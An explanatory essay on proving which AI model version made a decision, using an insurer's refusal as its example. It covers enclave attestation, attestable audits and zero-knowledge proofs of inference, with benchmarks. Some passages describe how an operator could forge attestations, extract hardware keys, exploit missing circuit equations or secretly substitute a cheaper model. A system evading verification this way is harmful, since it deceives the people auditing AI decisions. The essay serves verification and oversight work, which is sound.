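Large models are very slow without a GPU, and the processor's protection doesn't extend to an ordinary GPU. The insurer could send the calculation to an ordinary GPU and change the result on its way back.

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can attest to their own state, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes. Nvidia builds a secret key into each GPU and certifies it through a chain of certificates that ends at Nvidia's own root. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive the signing key for its reports, so different firmware produces a different signing key. A verifier checks the certificates, the signature, and the firmware and driver versions before the GPU is used.

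The enclave and the GPU also set up an encrypted session, so the insurer can't read or alter what passes between them. PAL\*M includes the GPU's attestation in the evidence that the processor signs. Without the GPU's attestation, the verifier has no evidence about where the arithmetic took place.

According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 left its own memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

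Secure enclaves can also run models with little loss of speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work on the same eight-GPU machine with protection on and off. With well-configured software, protection slowed inference by less than 1% on one GPU, about 1.5% on four and about 3% on eight. It slowed training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13%. Unadapted standard software slowed by 30 to 40% in some set-ups.

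Protection hardly slows the arithmetic, but it does slow communication. Each command from the processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 separate commands for each step of an answer, protection made the step 2.4 times as long. Recording all the commands in advance and sending them as one batch cut the slowdown to 4%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they assumed the hardware was secure. Still, their comparisons were well controlled, and an insurer could probably accept even the 40%.

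### Why the measured code has to be open

A measurement is a hash, so if the program is secret, the verifier learns only that "something with this digest is running", as Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit*. The insurer could write a secret program that runs version 4.3 but puts the hash of version 4.2 into the report. The processor would measure this program correctly and sign the report, and every check would succeed.

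So someone the patient trusts has to read the program's source code, and she needs a way to connect that code with the measurement. The processor measures the program that a compiler makes from this code, and compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, for instance because the compiler inserts the date. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can compile the published source and get exactly the same program, and therefore the same measurement.

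An alternative is to compile the program inside an enclave, which signs a report linking the hash of the source to the hash of the compiled program. *Kettle* (2026) presents such a system and compares it with reproducible builds. Reproducible builds require the least trust, but the verifier has to repeat the build. With an attested build, she only checks a signature and some hashes, but she has to trust the chipmaker for the build as well. The software that runs in the compiling enclave also has to be verified. Kettle's own releases are reproducible, so anyone can check that software by rebuilding it.

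The model can stay secret. Imamura describes an open-source program that loads the secret weights, hashes them and puts the hash into the attestation report. The verifier can trust the hash because she can read the program that computed it. The insurer would publish the server software and keep version 4.2 of its model secret.

This works only if everything that affects the score passes through the open program. A measurement taken at start-up doesn't cover libraries the program loads later, so the system has to measure those separately.

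If the program must also be secret, Imamura proposes running automatic checks on its source code inside an enclave, which then attests to the results. The prototype checked a Python script for syntax errors and known security weaknesses. Such checks might catch a careless mistake but are much less likely to catch a program written to misreport its weights.

### Attestable Audits

To check the insurer's second claim, the patient has to connect the version of the model that scored her file with the version an auditor tested. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that does this without showing the auditor the model's weights or showing the model's owner the test questions, which the owner could use to cheat.

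In each of the system's three protocols, the enclave first creates a new key pair and attests to the public key. The parties check the attestation and then encrypt their secrets so that only this enclave can read them.

The first protocol, preparation, is optional. The enclave compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer bits and publishes a report that links the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.

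In the audit protocol, the owner uploads the model, and the auditor uploads a test program and the questions. The enclave runs the test in a sealed compartment so that neither side's code can tamper with the rest of the enclave. The test produces a single overall result. The enclave signs a report that binds this result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the report in a public log.

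The inference protocol covers everyday use. A new enclave fetches the audit report from the log and loads a model only if its hash matches the one in the report. A user then sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer and a report binding together the model, prompt, answer and audit result. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that users could later take these reports to a regulator as evidence that an audit missed something.

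The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. It used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and the handling of toxic conversations. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on ordinary processors and an uncompressed one on a GPU.

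| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

A token is a word or part of a word. At these prices, the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary cores and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 instead of 48, but 21.7 is the ratio of the ordinary four-core machine's cost to the GPU's.

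A refusal letter of 1,000 tokens would cost about six cents in this enclave, far less than a treatment. The delay is a bigger problem, because the letter would take nine minutes instead of five seconds. Most of that delay comes from the lack of a GPU rather than from the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and the overhead later measured on Blackwell is far lower.

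Compression causes a subtler problem because it changes a model's weights and numerical precision, which makes the compressed model a different version. Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation for the original, but the report proves only that one came from the other, not that they behave alike. Their accuracy figures for the two differ by more than seven points, though part of that gap comes from a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. If the insurer audits a compressed version 4.2 but uses the full one, its second claim is true only of the compressed model, which did not process the patient's file.

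### What attestation adds to the running time

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) used Intel's SGX enclaves to back up the short documents in which companies describe their models and data. The enclaves attested to four kinds of fact: how an attribute such as sex is distributed in the training data, which data and settings produced a model, how accurate the model is on a given test, and which answer it gave to a given input.

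The largest of the six models had under 15 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and all six ran without a GPU. Attestation added about 2% or less to the time for the first three kinds of fact, but between 39% and 3,955% for a single answer. The highest figure is for a model that took less than a millisecond to answer, while the attestation took about 29 milliseconds.

Duddu and colleagues found a simple way to reduce the time that attestation adds. The enclave creates a signing key when it starts, has the hardware attest to that key once, and then signs each answer with it. For the smallest model, the added time fell from 29.7 milliseconds to 0.9.

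PAL\*M extended the approach to language models with up to eight billion weights, using Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100. Large training datasets created a new problem. They don't fit in the enclave's memory, so the enclave has to read records from an ordinary disk in random order, and the machine's owner could swap a record at any time.

Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record, together with its position in the data, as the enclave reads it. They turn each hash into a large number and multiply these numbers together, keeping the remainder after division by a fixed prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the same data always gives the same final value, whatever order the enclave reads it in. A changed record or a record in the wrong position gives a different value.

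These are some of their timings for data on disk, and for answers from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the small model GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Calculating statistics on the training data | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |
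| One answer | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| A session of 50 prompts | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |

The paper's own percentages are lower because they are shares of the total time, including the overhead. Both columns were measured on a machine with TDX enabled, so they don't include the time the enclave itself adds.

A single answer takes three times as long because the system hashes 15 gigabytes of weights. Hashing took 27 seconds, while producing the attestations took less than one second. The system hashed the weights only once for all 50 prompts in the session. An insurer would likewise hash them once when it starts its server each morning, as *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* proposes, so the added time per patient would be negligible.

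Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols, and confirmed that a cheating owner can't forge, replay or alter a report. They assumed that the hardware works as its makers describe, and they excluded physical attacks.

### Services in use

The best-known service of this kind is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that are too demanding for the AI models on Apple devices. Apple introduced it in 2024, using servers with Apple chips in its own data centres. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that some of the work would move to Google's servers (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). InfoQ (2026) noted that Apple neither owns nor operates these machines.

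Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the new setup, which combines Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's devices send requests only to software that Apple has signed. Apple promises to publish all the finished programs so that outside researchers can inspect them, and to let researchers examine live servers. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak users' data, attestation must trace back to at least two independent manufacturers.

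Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026, while the service was in preview. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) wrote that the platform meets Apple's goals for security and transparency, but they work for Google, which has an interest in that conclusion.

Apple built the service for privacy. A user's phone checks where her request is going, but the insurer's patient would also need a signed record of which model answered, and Apple's announcement doesn't mention one. An insurer could build a system that produces this record on rented machines. *Confidential LLM Inference* found in 2025 that Microsoft's and Google's clouds were already offering H100s with protection switched on.

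### When the prover owns the machine

Remote attestation depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret, even from people with physical access to the machine. Anyone who extracts that key can sign a report about any software and any weights without using an enclave.

Researchers have shown several times that this can happen. Intel (2025) acknowledged in October work by two academic teams showing that someone with physical access to a server could attack what SGX protects, including its attestation keys. The same month, SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reported that physical access was also enough to extract such keys from the newer Intel and AMD enclaves and defeat the attestation of GPUs that depend on them. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed that a server's operator could forge AMD's attestation reports even without physical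 access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

AMD has issued firmware updates for the last of these. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks remain out of scope for its products, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD said the same and planned no fix. There was no evidence at the time that anyone had used the newer attack outside a laboratory. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to withstand.

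The makers have a reasonable case when a customer rents a machine in a guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers or other tenants. But the patient distrusts the insurer, and if the insurer runs the enclave in its own server room, an attestation proves little if the insurer is determined to cheat. It still makes lying harder, because one dishonest employee can type a false entry into a log, while extracting a key takes equipment, expertise and people who will keep quiet about it. An insurer might not go to that trouble over routine refusals, but a state that wants to deceive another state about its AI systems might well do so.

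Imamura would solve this by having a neutral third party host the machine, preferably a large cloud provider that tightly controls its data centres. The verifier then needs to know that a report came from one of those machines and not from one on the insurer's premises. Intel notes that owners can identify their machines through the certificates they hold, and Apple's hardware ledger appears to serve a similar purpose. The patient now has to trust the cloud provider not to help the insurer, which is also its customer. But a provider that cheated for one customer would risk its business with all the others.

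Revocation deals with flaws that an update can fix. After an update, the chipmaker stops vouching for machines that lack it, and their reports fail verification. This can be slow. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* shows that for TDX flaws disclosed on 10 February 2026, verifiers could get the new checking data at once if they asked for it, but those using the standard setting get it on 10 February 2027. The patient's software should ask for the data early, but its developer may have kept the standard setting.

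Trust in old reports is harder to restore. The ETH Zurich researchers told AMD about their finding in August 2025, eight months before it became public. A log can prove that the insurer's report existed in March 2026, but not that it was genuine, since someone might already have known how to forge it. Imamura proposes repeating the work on a repaired machine and issuing a new report. That is enough for an audit, but in the case of the insurer's refusal, a repeat can show at best that version 4.2 gives this score for the patient's file, not that the insurer used version 4.2 when it made the decision.

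Revocation also can't help with a stolen key until somebody notices the theft. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem because they don't rely on secret keys in hardware, but Imamura considers them impractical for heavy work such as compiling software or auditing its code with an AI model.

The remaining option is to demand attestations from several makers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each step separately on different makers' hardware. If the patient insists on matching reports from an Intel and an AMD machine, the insurer has to break both to deceive her. An Intel processor with an Nvidia GPU doesn't offer the same protection, because the GPU's attestation depends on the processor's. Different makers' hardware can also share weaknesses, and the attack that SecurityWeek reported worked on both Intel and AMD. Using two machines also makes the insurer's weights easier to steal, because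 the insurer has to load them into both enclaves and a thief needs to break only one.

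## Zero-knowledge proofs that a hidden model gave an answer

Even if reports from two chipmakers match, the patient still has to trust the chipmakers. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need. The insurer's computer produces the proof, which is a file of numbers, and the patient's laptop checks it using only arithmetic. She can therefore rely on the proof even though she has good reason to distrust the computer that made it.

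The obstacle has been the time needed to generate a proof. In 2024, proving a single run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took over an hour. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves answers from a model with 400 billion weights at 110 tokens a second on one GPU, as Razzaq reported in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026).

### The exact statement

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write the model as a function f with secret weights θ that turns an input x into an output y. Suppose the insurer published a commitment A to its weights before it refused anyone. It then has to prove this:

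the insurer knows weights θ such that A is a commitment to θ and f<sub>θ</sub>(x) = y.

The patient sees A, her file x and her score y, but not θ.

The statement specifies no date or machine. It would be true even if the insurer had guessed the score without running the model that day. This hardly matters if the insurer logged A and the score at the time, because the logged score is still the one version 4.2 gives, however the insurer got it. It also means the insurer can wait for a complaint before spending anything on a proof. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is designed to catch companies that secretly answer with a smaller, cheaper model. Qu and colleagues suggest that regulators could query such a service anonymously, demand proofs of the answers and penalise a company that fails to supply them.

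The statement also has to cover the system prompt, which is part of the model version. In zkGPT the model's entire input is public, so the patient would see the prompt. An insurer that wants to hide the prompt has to commit to it as well and prove that the model's input included it.

### Turning real numbers into integers

Models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after every operation. The proofs need exact arithmetic, so they use a finite field, which consists of the integers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. After each addition or multiplication, the computer keeps only the remainder on division by p, so −25 becomes p − 25.

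Quantisation turns the model's real numbers into integers by dividing each one by a scale and rounding. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.731 becomes 73 and an input of 2.46 becomes 246. Their product is 17,958, at a scale of 0.0001. To return to the old scale, the prover divides the product by 100 and rounds, which gives 180, or 1.80, compared with the exact answer of 1.79826.

Without this rescaling, the numbers would grow with every layer until they exceeded p and wrapped around. But each rescaling involves a division and a rounding, which are harder to prove than the multiplication.

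### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying matrices of weights by matrices that represent the text. Repeating the multiplication would take the verifier as long as it took the prover. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster check in the 1970s.

Suppose the prover claims that WX = C, where

- W has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4)
- X has the rows (1, 5) and (2, 0)
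- C has the rows (4, 10) and (11, 15)

Once the prover has sent C, the verifier picks a random vector, say r = (3, 7), and multiplies both sides by it. On the left, Xr is (38, 6), and multiplying W by this gives (82, 138). On the right, Cr is also (82, 138), so she accepts.

If the prover had claimed 16 instead of 15 in the last position, the right side would have been (82, 145) and she would have rejected it. She would miss this error only if the second number in r were 0. In general, when she draws the numbers in r from a field with p elements, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p.

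For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications of numbers. Freivalds' test takes about 50 million.

The patient can't use the test as it stands because she would need W, which contains the secret weights.

### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, reduces her need for W to a single number. It proves that a polynomial g in n variables adds up to H when every variable takes the values 0 and 1. There are 2<sup>n</sup> terms in this sum, but the verifier never adds them up. The protocol removes one variable per round:

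1. The prover sends a polynomial s(X) in one variable. It should equal the sum of g when the first variable is X and all the others run through 0 and 1.
2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = H. She then picks a random field element r and fixes the first variable at r. The prover now has to show that the remaining sum equals s(r).
3. They repeat this for each of the other variables.
4. Every variable now has a random value, and no sum is left. The verifier compares the prover's last number with the value of g at this one random point.

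Take g(x, y) = 3x + y + 2xy. Its values at the four 0/1 inputs are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so their sum H is 10. The prover sends s(X) = 8X + 1, and the verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 9 = 10. She picks 5 for x. Since s(5) = 41, the new claim is that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 41. The prover sends 11Y + 15, and she checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 15 + 26 = 41. She picks 7 for y, which makes the claimed value of g(5, 7) 92. Finally, she computes g(5, 7) herself and also gets 92.

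Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 11. The true polynomial 8X + 1 would fail the verifier's first check, so the prover has to send another one, such as 9X + 1. At X = 5 this gives 46, while the true remaining sum is 41, so the prover must now defend another false claim, with one fewer variable. The two polynomials agree only at X = 0, so the prover's next claim would be true only if the verifier happened to pick 0.

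Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so a false claim turns into a true one with probability at most d/|F| in each round and at most nd/|F| over all n rounds, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. In a field of about 2<sup>254</sup> elements, which is a common size, the error with 40 variables of degree 2 is at most 80/2<sup>254</sup>, or about 2<sup>−248</sup>. The commitments are usually the weaker part. Qu and colleagues estimate that theirs provide around 100 bits of security, so breaking them would take about 2<sup>100</sup> steps.

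Sum-check applies to a matrix product because each entry C(i, k) is the sum of W(i, j) × X(j, k) over all j. The prover writes the row and column numbers in binary and turns each matrix into a polynomial with one variable per binary digit. The polynomial gives the matrix's entries when its variables are 0 or 1, and it can also be evaluated at other points. The verifier picks random points for i and k, which mixes all the rows and columns much as Freivalds' vector does. The prover then uses sum-check to prove the sum over j. For a matrix with 768 columns, which the prover pads with zeros to 1,024, this takes ten rounds.

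At the end, the patient needs only the value of W's polynomial at one random point. A polynomial commitment lets the prover reveal this value and prove it correct without revealing the rest of the polynomial. The A in the statement has to be a polynomial commitment, so an insurer that has published only an ordinary hash of its weights file will find it much harder to use these proofs later.

### Lookup arguments

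Between the matrix products, a model uses divisions, square roots and exponentials, which have no direct counterpart in field arithmetic. Some earlier systems imitated them with long chains of additions and multiplications, which could take thousands of equations for one exponential.

Qu and colleagues let the prover supply the result and prove only that it is correct, which is often much easier. Suppose the prover says that the square root of 30 rounds to 5. This is true exactly if

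(2 × 5 − 1)² ≤ 4 × 30 < (2 × 5 + 1)²,

and indeed 81 ≤ 120 < 121. For an answer of 6 the lower limit would be 121, and the check would fail. Division works in a similar way.

However, "less than" means little in a field whose numbers wrap around. The prover therefore shows that the differences, here 39 and 0, are in a table of permitted numbers from 0 to some limit. A lookup argument is a proof that every entry in a secret list occurs in a public table. The same method also handles exponentials, with a table that lists every possible input next to its output.

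Lagrange Labs, a company that develops proof systems, uses a lookup method called logup in its system, according to its project page, Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve*. If the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the secret list is 2, 2, 3, the prover shows that

1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 3) = 2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 3).

The left side of the equation has a fraction for each entry in the secret list. The right side has a fraction for each table entry the list uses, multiplied by the number of times that entry appears in the list. If the list contained a 5, the left side would include 1/(X − 5), and nothing from the table could match it. The verifier tests the equation at a random X, and a protocol built on sum-check proves that the prover added the fractions correctly.

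Tables for range checks can be enormous. zkGPT uses a lookup method called Lasso, which splits one lookup in a large, regular table into several lookups in small ones. For example, four tables of 256 entries can replace one table of 2<sup>32</sup> (more than four billion) entries.

Merging neighbouring roundings into one cut the time zkGPT needed to prove a run of GPT-2 from 33.2 seconds to 21.8. Lookups still took 12.1 of those 21.8 seconds, because every rounding needs a range check. The matrix products, which dominate when a model runs normally, took much less work to prove. Quantised weights in zkGPT have at most 65,537 possible values, so the prover can calculate many products once and reuse them. This reduced the time for all of GPT-2's matrix products from 9.8 seconds to 1.5 on a single thread.

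### Linking the layers

Proofs of separate layers can be combined into a proof of the whole model only if each layer's output is shown to be the next layer's input. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, links the layers by working backwards from a claim about the final output. At each layer, it uses sum-check to turn the current claim into one about the layer before, until the only claims left are about the input, which the patient has, and the committed weights.

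In Qu and colleagues' method, the prover commits to the rounded results of every layer at the start, so it has all the values it needs to work on many layers at once.

*NANOZK* proves each layer separately and offers a way to choose the most informative layers when proving all of them would be impractical. Proving fewer layers saves time, but the guarantee covers only the chosen layers. As noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out, *NANOZK* acknowledges that full soundness requires verifying every layer.

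### Hiding the weights and removing the questioner

Nothing so far keeps the weights secret. In the sum-check example, the prover sent 8X + 1 and 11Y + 15, and anyone can work out the coefficients of g from them. In a real proof, those coefficients depend on the weights.

The usual remedy is a masking polynomial, which disguises every message the prover sends. Before the first round, the prover commits to a random polynomial m and states its sum M. The verifier picks a random number ρ, and they run sum-check on g + ρm, whose sum should be H + ρM. The commitments also need salts. Qu and colleagues prove that zkGPT is complete and sound, and say that masking polynomials can add the zero-knowledge property. A fast proof system may therefore not be zero-knowledge, and an insurer should check that the one it chooses includes the masks.

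The protocol also needs a verifier present to pick the random numbers. A transcript of the exchange would not convince a judge, because the patient and the insurer could have agreed on the numbers in advance. The Fiat–Shamir transformation replaces the verifier's choices with hashes. In each round, the prover hashes A, the input, the output and every message so far, and uses the result as the next random number. The prover can't know that number before fixing its message, and changing the message changes the number. The patient recomputes the hashes when she checks the proof.

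This turns the proof into a file that anyone can check at any time. The prover can make as many attempts as it likes in private, so the chance that a false proof passes has to be negligible. One in a million would be tolerable with a live verifier, but not here.

Some proof systems can't use this transformation. Qu and colleagues compared zkGPT with a system by Lu and colleagues that requires a live exchange of 2.24 gigabytes for each proof. A zkGPT proof is 101 kilobytes, small enough to email to a court.

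### How fast the proofs have become

The table's first three rows come from tests by Qu and colleagues, who ran two earlier systems, ZKML and zkLLM, alongside their own. The fourth row comes from Wang (2025), *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, and the DeepProve rows come from Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), *DeepProve*. The figures for Attestable, a start-up, come from noze. FlashProve's checking time comes from a Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*.

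| System | What it proved | Hardware | Proving | Checking | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2 | 16-core server | 4,026 s | 12.1 s | Floating-point arithmetic |
| zkLLM (2024) | GPT-2 | One A100 GPU | 15.8 s | 0.54 s | Parts of the process outside its main components |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 16-core server | 21.8 s | 0.35 s | Every output token but one |
| ZK-DeepSeek (2025) | One matrix product in DeepSeek-V3 | Desktop computer | 204,138 s | 0.32 s | A proof of the whole model |
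| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | One machine | 174 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 s | Floating-point arithmetic |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | One machine | 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 s | Floating-point arithmetic |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 GPU | 53 to 77 tokens a second | 0.16 to 0.65 s | Texts over 16,000 tokens; floating-point matrix products |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | One H100 GPU | 110 tokens a second | 17 s | The weights before quantisation |

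The entries about what zkLLM and zkGPT left out are based on Gailly and colleagues, who built a competing system. The tests also used different hardware and amounts of text, so the ratio of their speeds would not measure progress accurately. For instance, zkGPT took longer than zkLLM but ran on a processor with about a thirtieth of the computing power of zkLLM's GPU.

Proving ZK-DeepSeek's matrix product took more than two days. By Wang's figures, about 95% of that time went into proofs about the weights, which the prover can reuse for every later input. The next input would take about two and a half hours, but that covers only one product in a model with 671 billion weights. Wang timed only some of the model's components.

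DeepProve was the first system to prove a complete answer, according to Gailly and colleagues. A language model writes one token at a time, rereading everything before it, so proving the steps one after another would repeat a lot of work. DeepProve lets the model finish the answer normally, then in effect proves that each token was the one the model ranked highest at that position. Because the model always picks its top choice, the insurer can't run the same file repeatedly until chance produces a refusal.

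Spreading the work over several machines raised DeepProve's speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. Lagrange Labs lists 67 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 27 for Gemma 3 on a single server with 24 cores and 504 gigabytes of memory.

*OpenLLM*, by Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), aims more at flexibility. It breaks a model into standard operations, each with its own non-interactive proof, so developers can assemble proofs for new models from existing parts. Yang and colleagues report smaller proofs, less computation to check them, and less loss of numerical accuracy than in earlier systems.

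Models still run much faster without proofs. In Schnabl and colleagues' audit experiment, the unprotected GPU produced 202 tokens a second from a model with eight billion weights. On one machine, DeepProve proved about three tokens a second for GPT-2, whose smallest version is about 65 times smaller than that model. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmarks in which proving took at least 10,000 times as much work as running the model.

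FlashProve has reduced this overhead to between 70 and 95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Part of the gain comes from Llama 4 Maverick being a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. It uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion, and the work of proving depends only on the weights used. According to 杨, the quantised weights take up 232 gigabytes and the GPU has 80, so the system loads them in pieces and discards each piece after use.

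Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, but the insurer does this only once per version. Each proof combines around 2,000 runs of sum-check and is about 19 megabytes. Its security relies on a hash function, whereas zkGPT's commitments rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. This matters in long disputes because a proof, like a signature, can become unreliable if its cryptography is later broken.

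At 110 tokens a second, proving a 1,000-token refusal letter would take nine seconds. If the same speed applies to reading, a 20,000-token medical file would add about three minutes. That is too slow for a chatbot but acceptable for an insurer that has weeks to answer a complaint. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes other uses, such as detecting a service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model or checking that AI companies comply with limits on the pace of development.

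### The integer model and the floating-point model

Most of these systems prove calculations done with integers, but the insurer's server probably uses floating-point numbers. If so, the proof covers a different version of the model from the one that scored the patient.

A quantised model usually behaves like the original. Qu and colleagues measured how badly GPT-2 predicted text before and after quantisation, using a standard scale where lower is better. Its score rose from 29.3 to 29.5 on one set of texts and by 0.3 and 0.4 on two others. DeepProve's quantised GPT-2 also stayed close to the original, scoring at least 99.6% on the similarity measure Lagrange Labs used.

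These averages give little information about a borderline case. Suppose the insurer pays for a treatment if the score is at least 0.5. The floating-point model gives the patient 0.499 and the integer model gives her 0.501. The insurer honestly follows its procedure and refuses to pay based on the floating-point score, but it can't prove that refusal because it can only prove the integer model's score, which is above the threshold.

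The simplest solution is for the insurer to use the integer model for its decisions, so that it proves the same calculation it used. The auditor then has to test the integer model as well. An integer model can require more memory. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 680 gigabytes in their original form and 2.5 terabytes in Wang's integer version. The integer model is probably still the best choice for an insurer, which has little reason to prefer floating point for a score.

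Another approach is to prove the floating-point operations themselves. Attestable does this for everything except the matrix products, which it converts to 8-bit integers. As of August 2026, the company had not said which proof system it used, so outsiders could not analyse the proof system's soundness, as noze noted.

A third option is to prove only that the claimed output y is close to C(x), the value that exact arithmetic would give. Bitan and colleagues (2026) showed how to run sum-check with approximate numbers, and *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended this to whole circuits of additions and multiplications. The verifier always accepts an honest prover if y is within Δ<sub>0</sub> of C(x), and almost always rejects if y is more than a larger limit, Δ, away. Between the two limits there is no guarantee.

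Ordinary sum-check fails with approximate numbers because the error from a false claim can shrink until it looks like rounding. In the earlier example, the false polynomial 9X + 1 differs from the true one, 8X + 1, by X. In a finite field, this difference is either zero or nonzero, and it is zero only at X = 0. With real numbers, a random choice of 0.001 shrinks an error of 1 to 0.001, which the verifier could mistake for rounding. The random choices may shrink the error a little in every round.

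Das and colleagues control the shrinking in two ways. They take all the random points from the unit circle in the complex plane, where they can bound how small an error is likely to become. They also set each step's permitted error by working backwards from the input, so that an output error larger than Δ almost certainly stays above the permitted error at every step.

The method is theoretical so far, and it may require very high numerical precision. In the paper's analysis, the number of extra digits sufficient to guarantee the result grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the circuit. Large language models are deep, and GPUs often run them with 16 bits per number or fewer. If the method becomes practical, it would suit the insurer well in clear cases. A score of 0.43 with a Δ of 0.01 is definitely below 0.5, but a score of 0.499 with the same Δ could be on either side of 0.5, so the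 proof would not settle the patient's case.

### Mistakes in the circuit

A proof system checks a list of equations, called a circuit, that developers or their software derive from the model. The proof shows that some set of secret numbers satisfies every equation in the list. If an equation is missing, numbers that don't come from the model may satisfy the rest, and a prover who knows about the gap can get a false output accepted. Xue and colleagues note that such gaps have let attackers forge transactions in other systems that use zero-knowledge proofs. The patient would see nothing wrong, because she receives only the proof, and it passes.

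Developers also have a reason to remove equations, since each one adds to the proving time. Xue and colleagues examined circuits from two widely used tools and found that up to 48.7% of the equations were redundant. Removing them cut proving time by a third on average and by up to 72.8%. But two equations may each be redundant only because the other is present, so a developer who tests them one at a time could mistakenly remove both. Xue and colleagues' software avoids this by deleting an equation only if it can still derive the same fact from those that remain.

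The strongest protection is a computer-checked mathematical proof that the system is correct. 杨 reports that over 95% of FlashProve's published files by size, nearly 400 megabytes, consists of such proofs in the language Lean, and that Anthropic's AI model Claude did most of the work. Somebody still has to confirm that the theorems describe the right property, but that is far less work than searching the whole program for a missing equation. FlashProve is open source, so a regulator could check the theorems.

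### What the proof takes as given

To check a proof, the patient's software normally needs the model's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and how they connect. The insurer may regard that as a trade secret too. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) aims to hide the architecture as well, because verification in earlier methods depended on it. An insurer that uses a well-known open model with its own weights gives away very little by disclosing the architecture.

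As with any process property, a valid proof doesn't guarantee that the score is medically right, because the model may be poor or its input wrong. If the hospital entered the wrong blood test result, the patient's copy of the file contains the same mistake, and the insurer can still correctly prove the score version 4.2 produced from it.

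## Checking the model version by re-running and sampling

A zero-knowledge proof can show which model gave a single answer, but most servers aren't set up to generate such proofs. An easier way to get evidence for the insurer's first claim, that version 4.2 scored the case, is to rerun the model on past cases and compare the results with the log. A random sample of a few hundred cases can reveal a good deal about the rest.

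### What counts as a version

Suppose the insurer has published a hash of version 4.2's weights. The hash stays valid if the insurer then

- rounds the weights to fewer bits each time it loads them
- adds a sentence to the system prompt
- takes away a tool, such as a search of medical guidelines
- raises the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words
- changes its routing rule, so that one case in five goes to a cheaper model.

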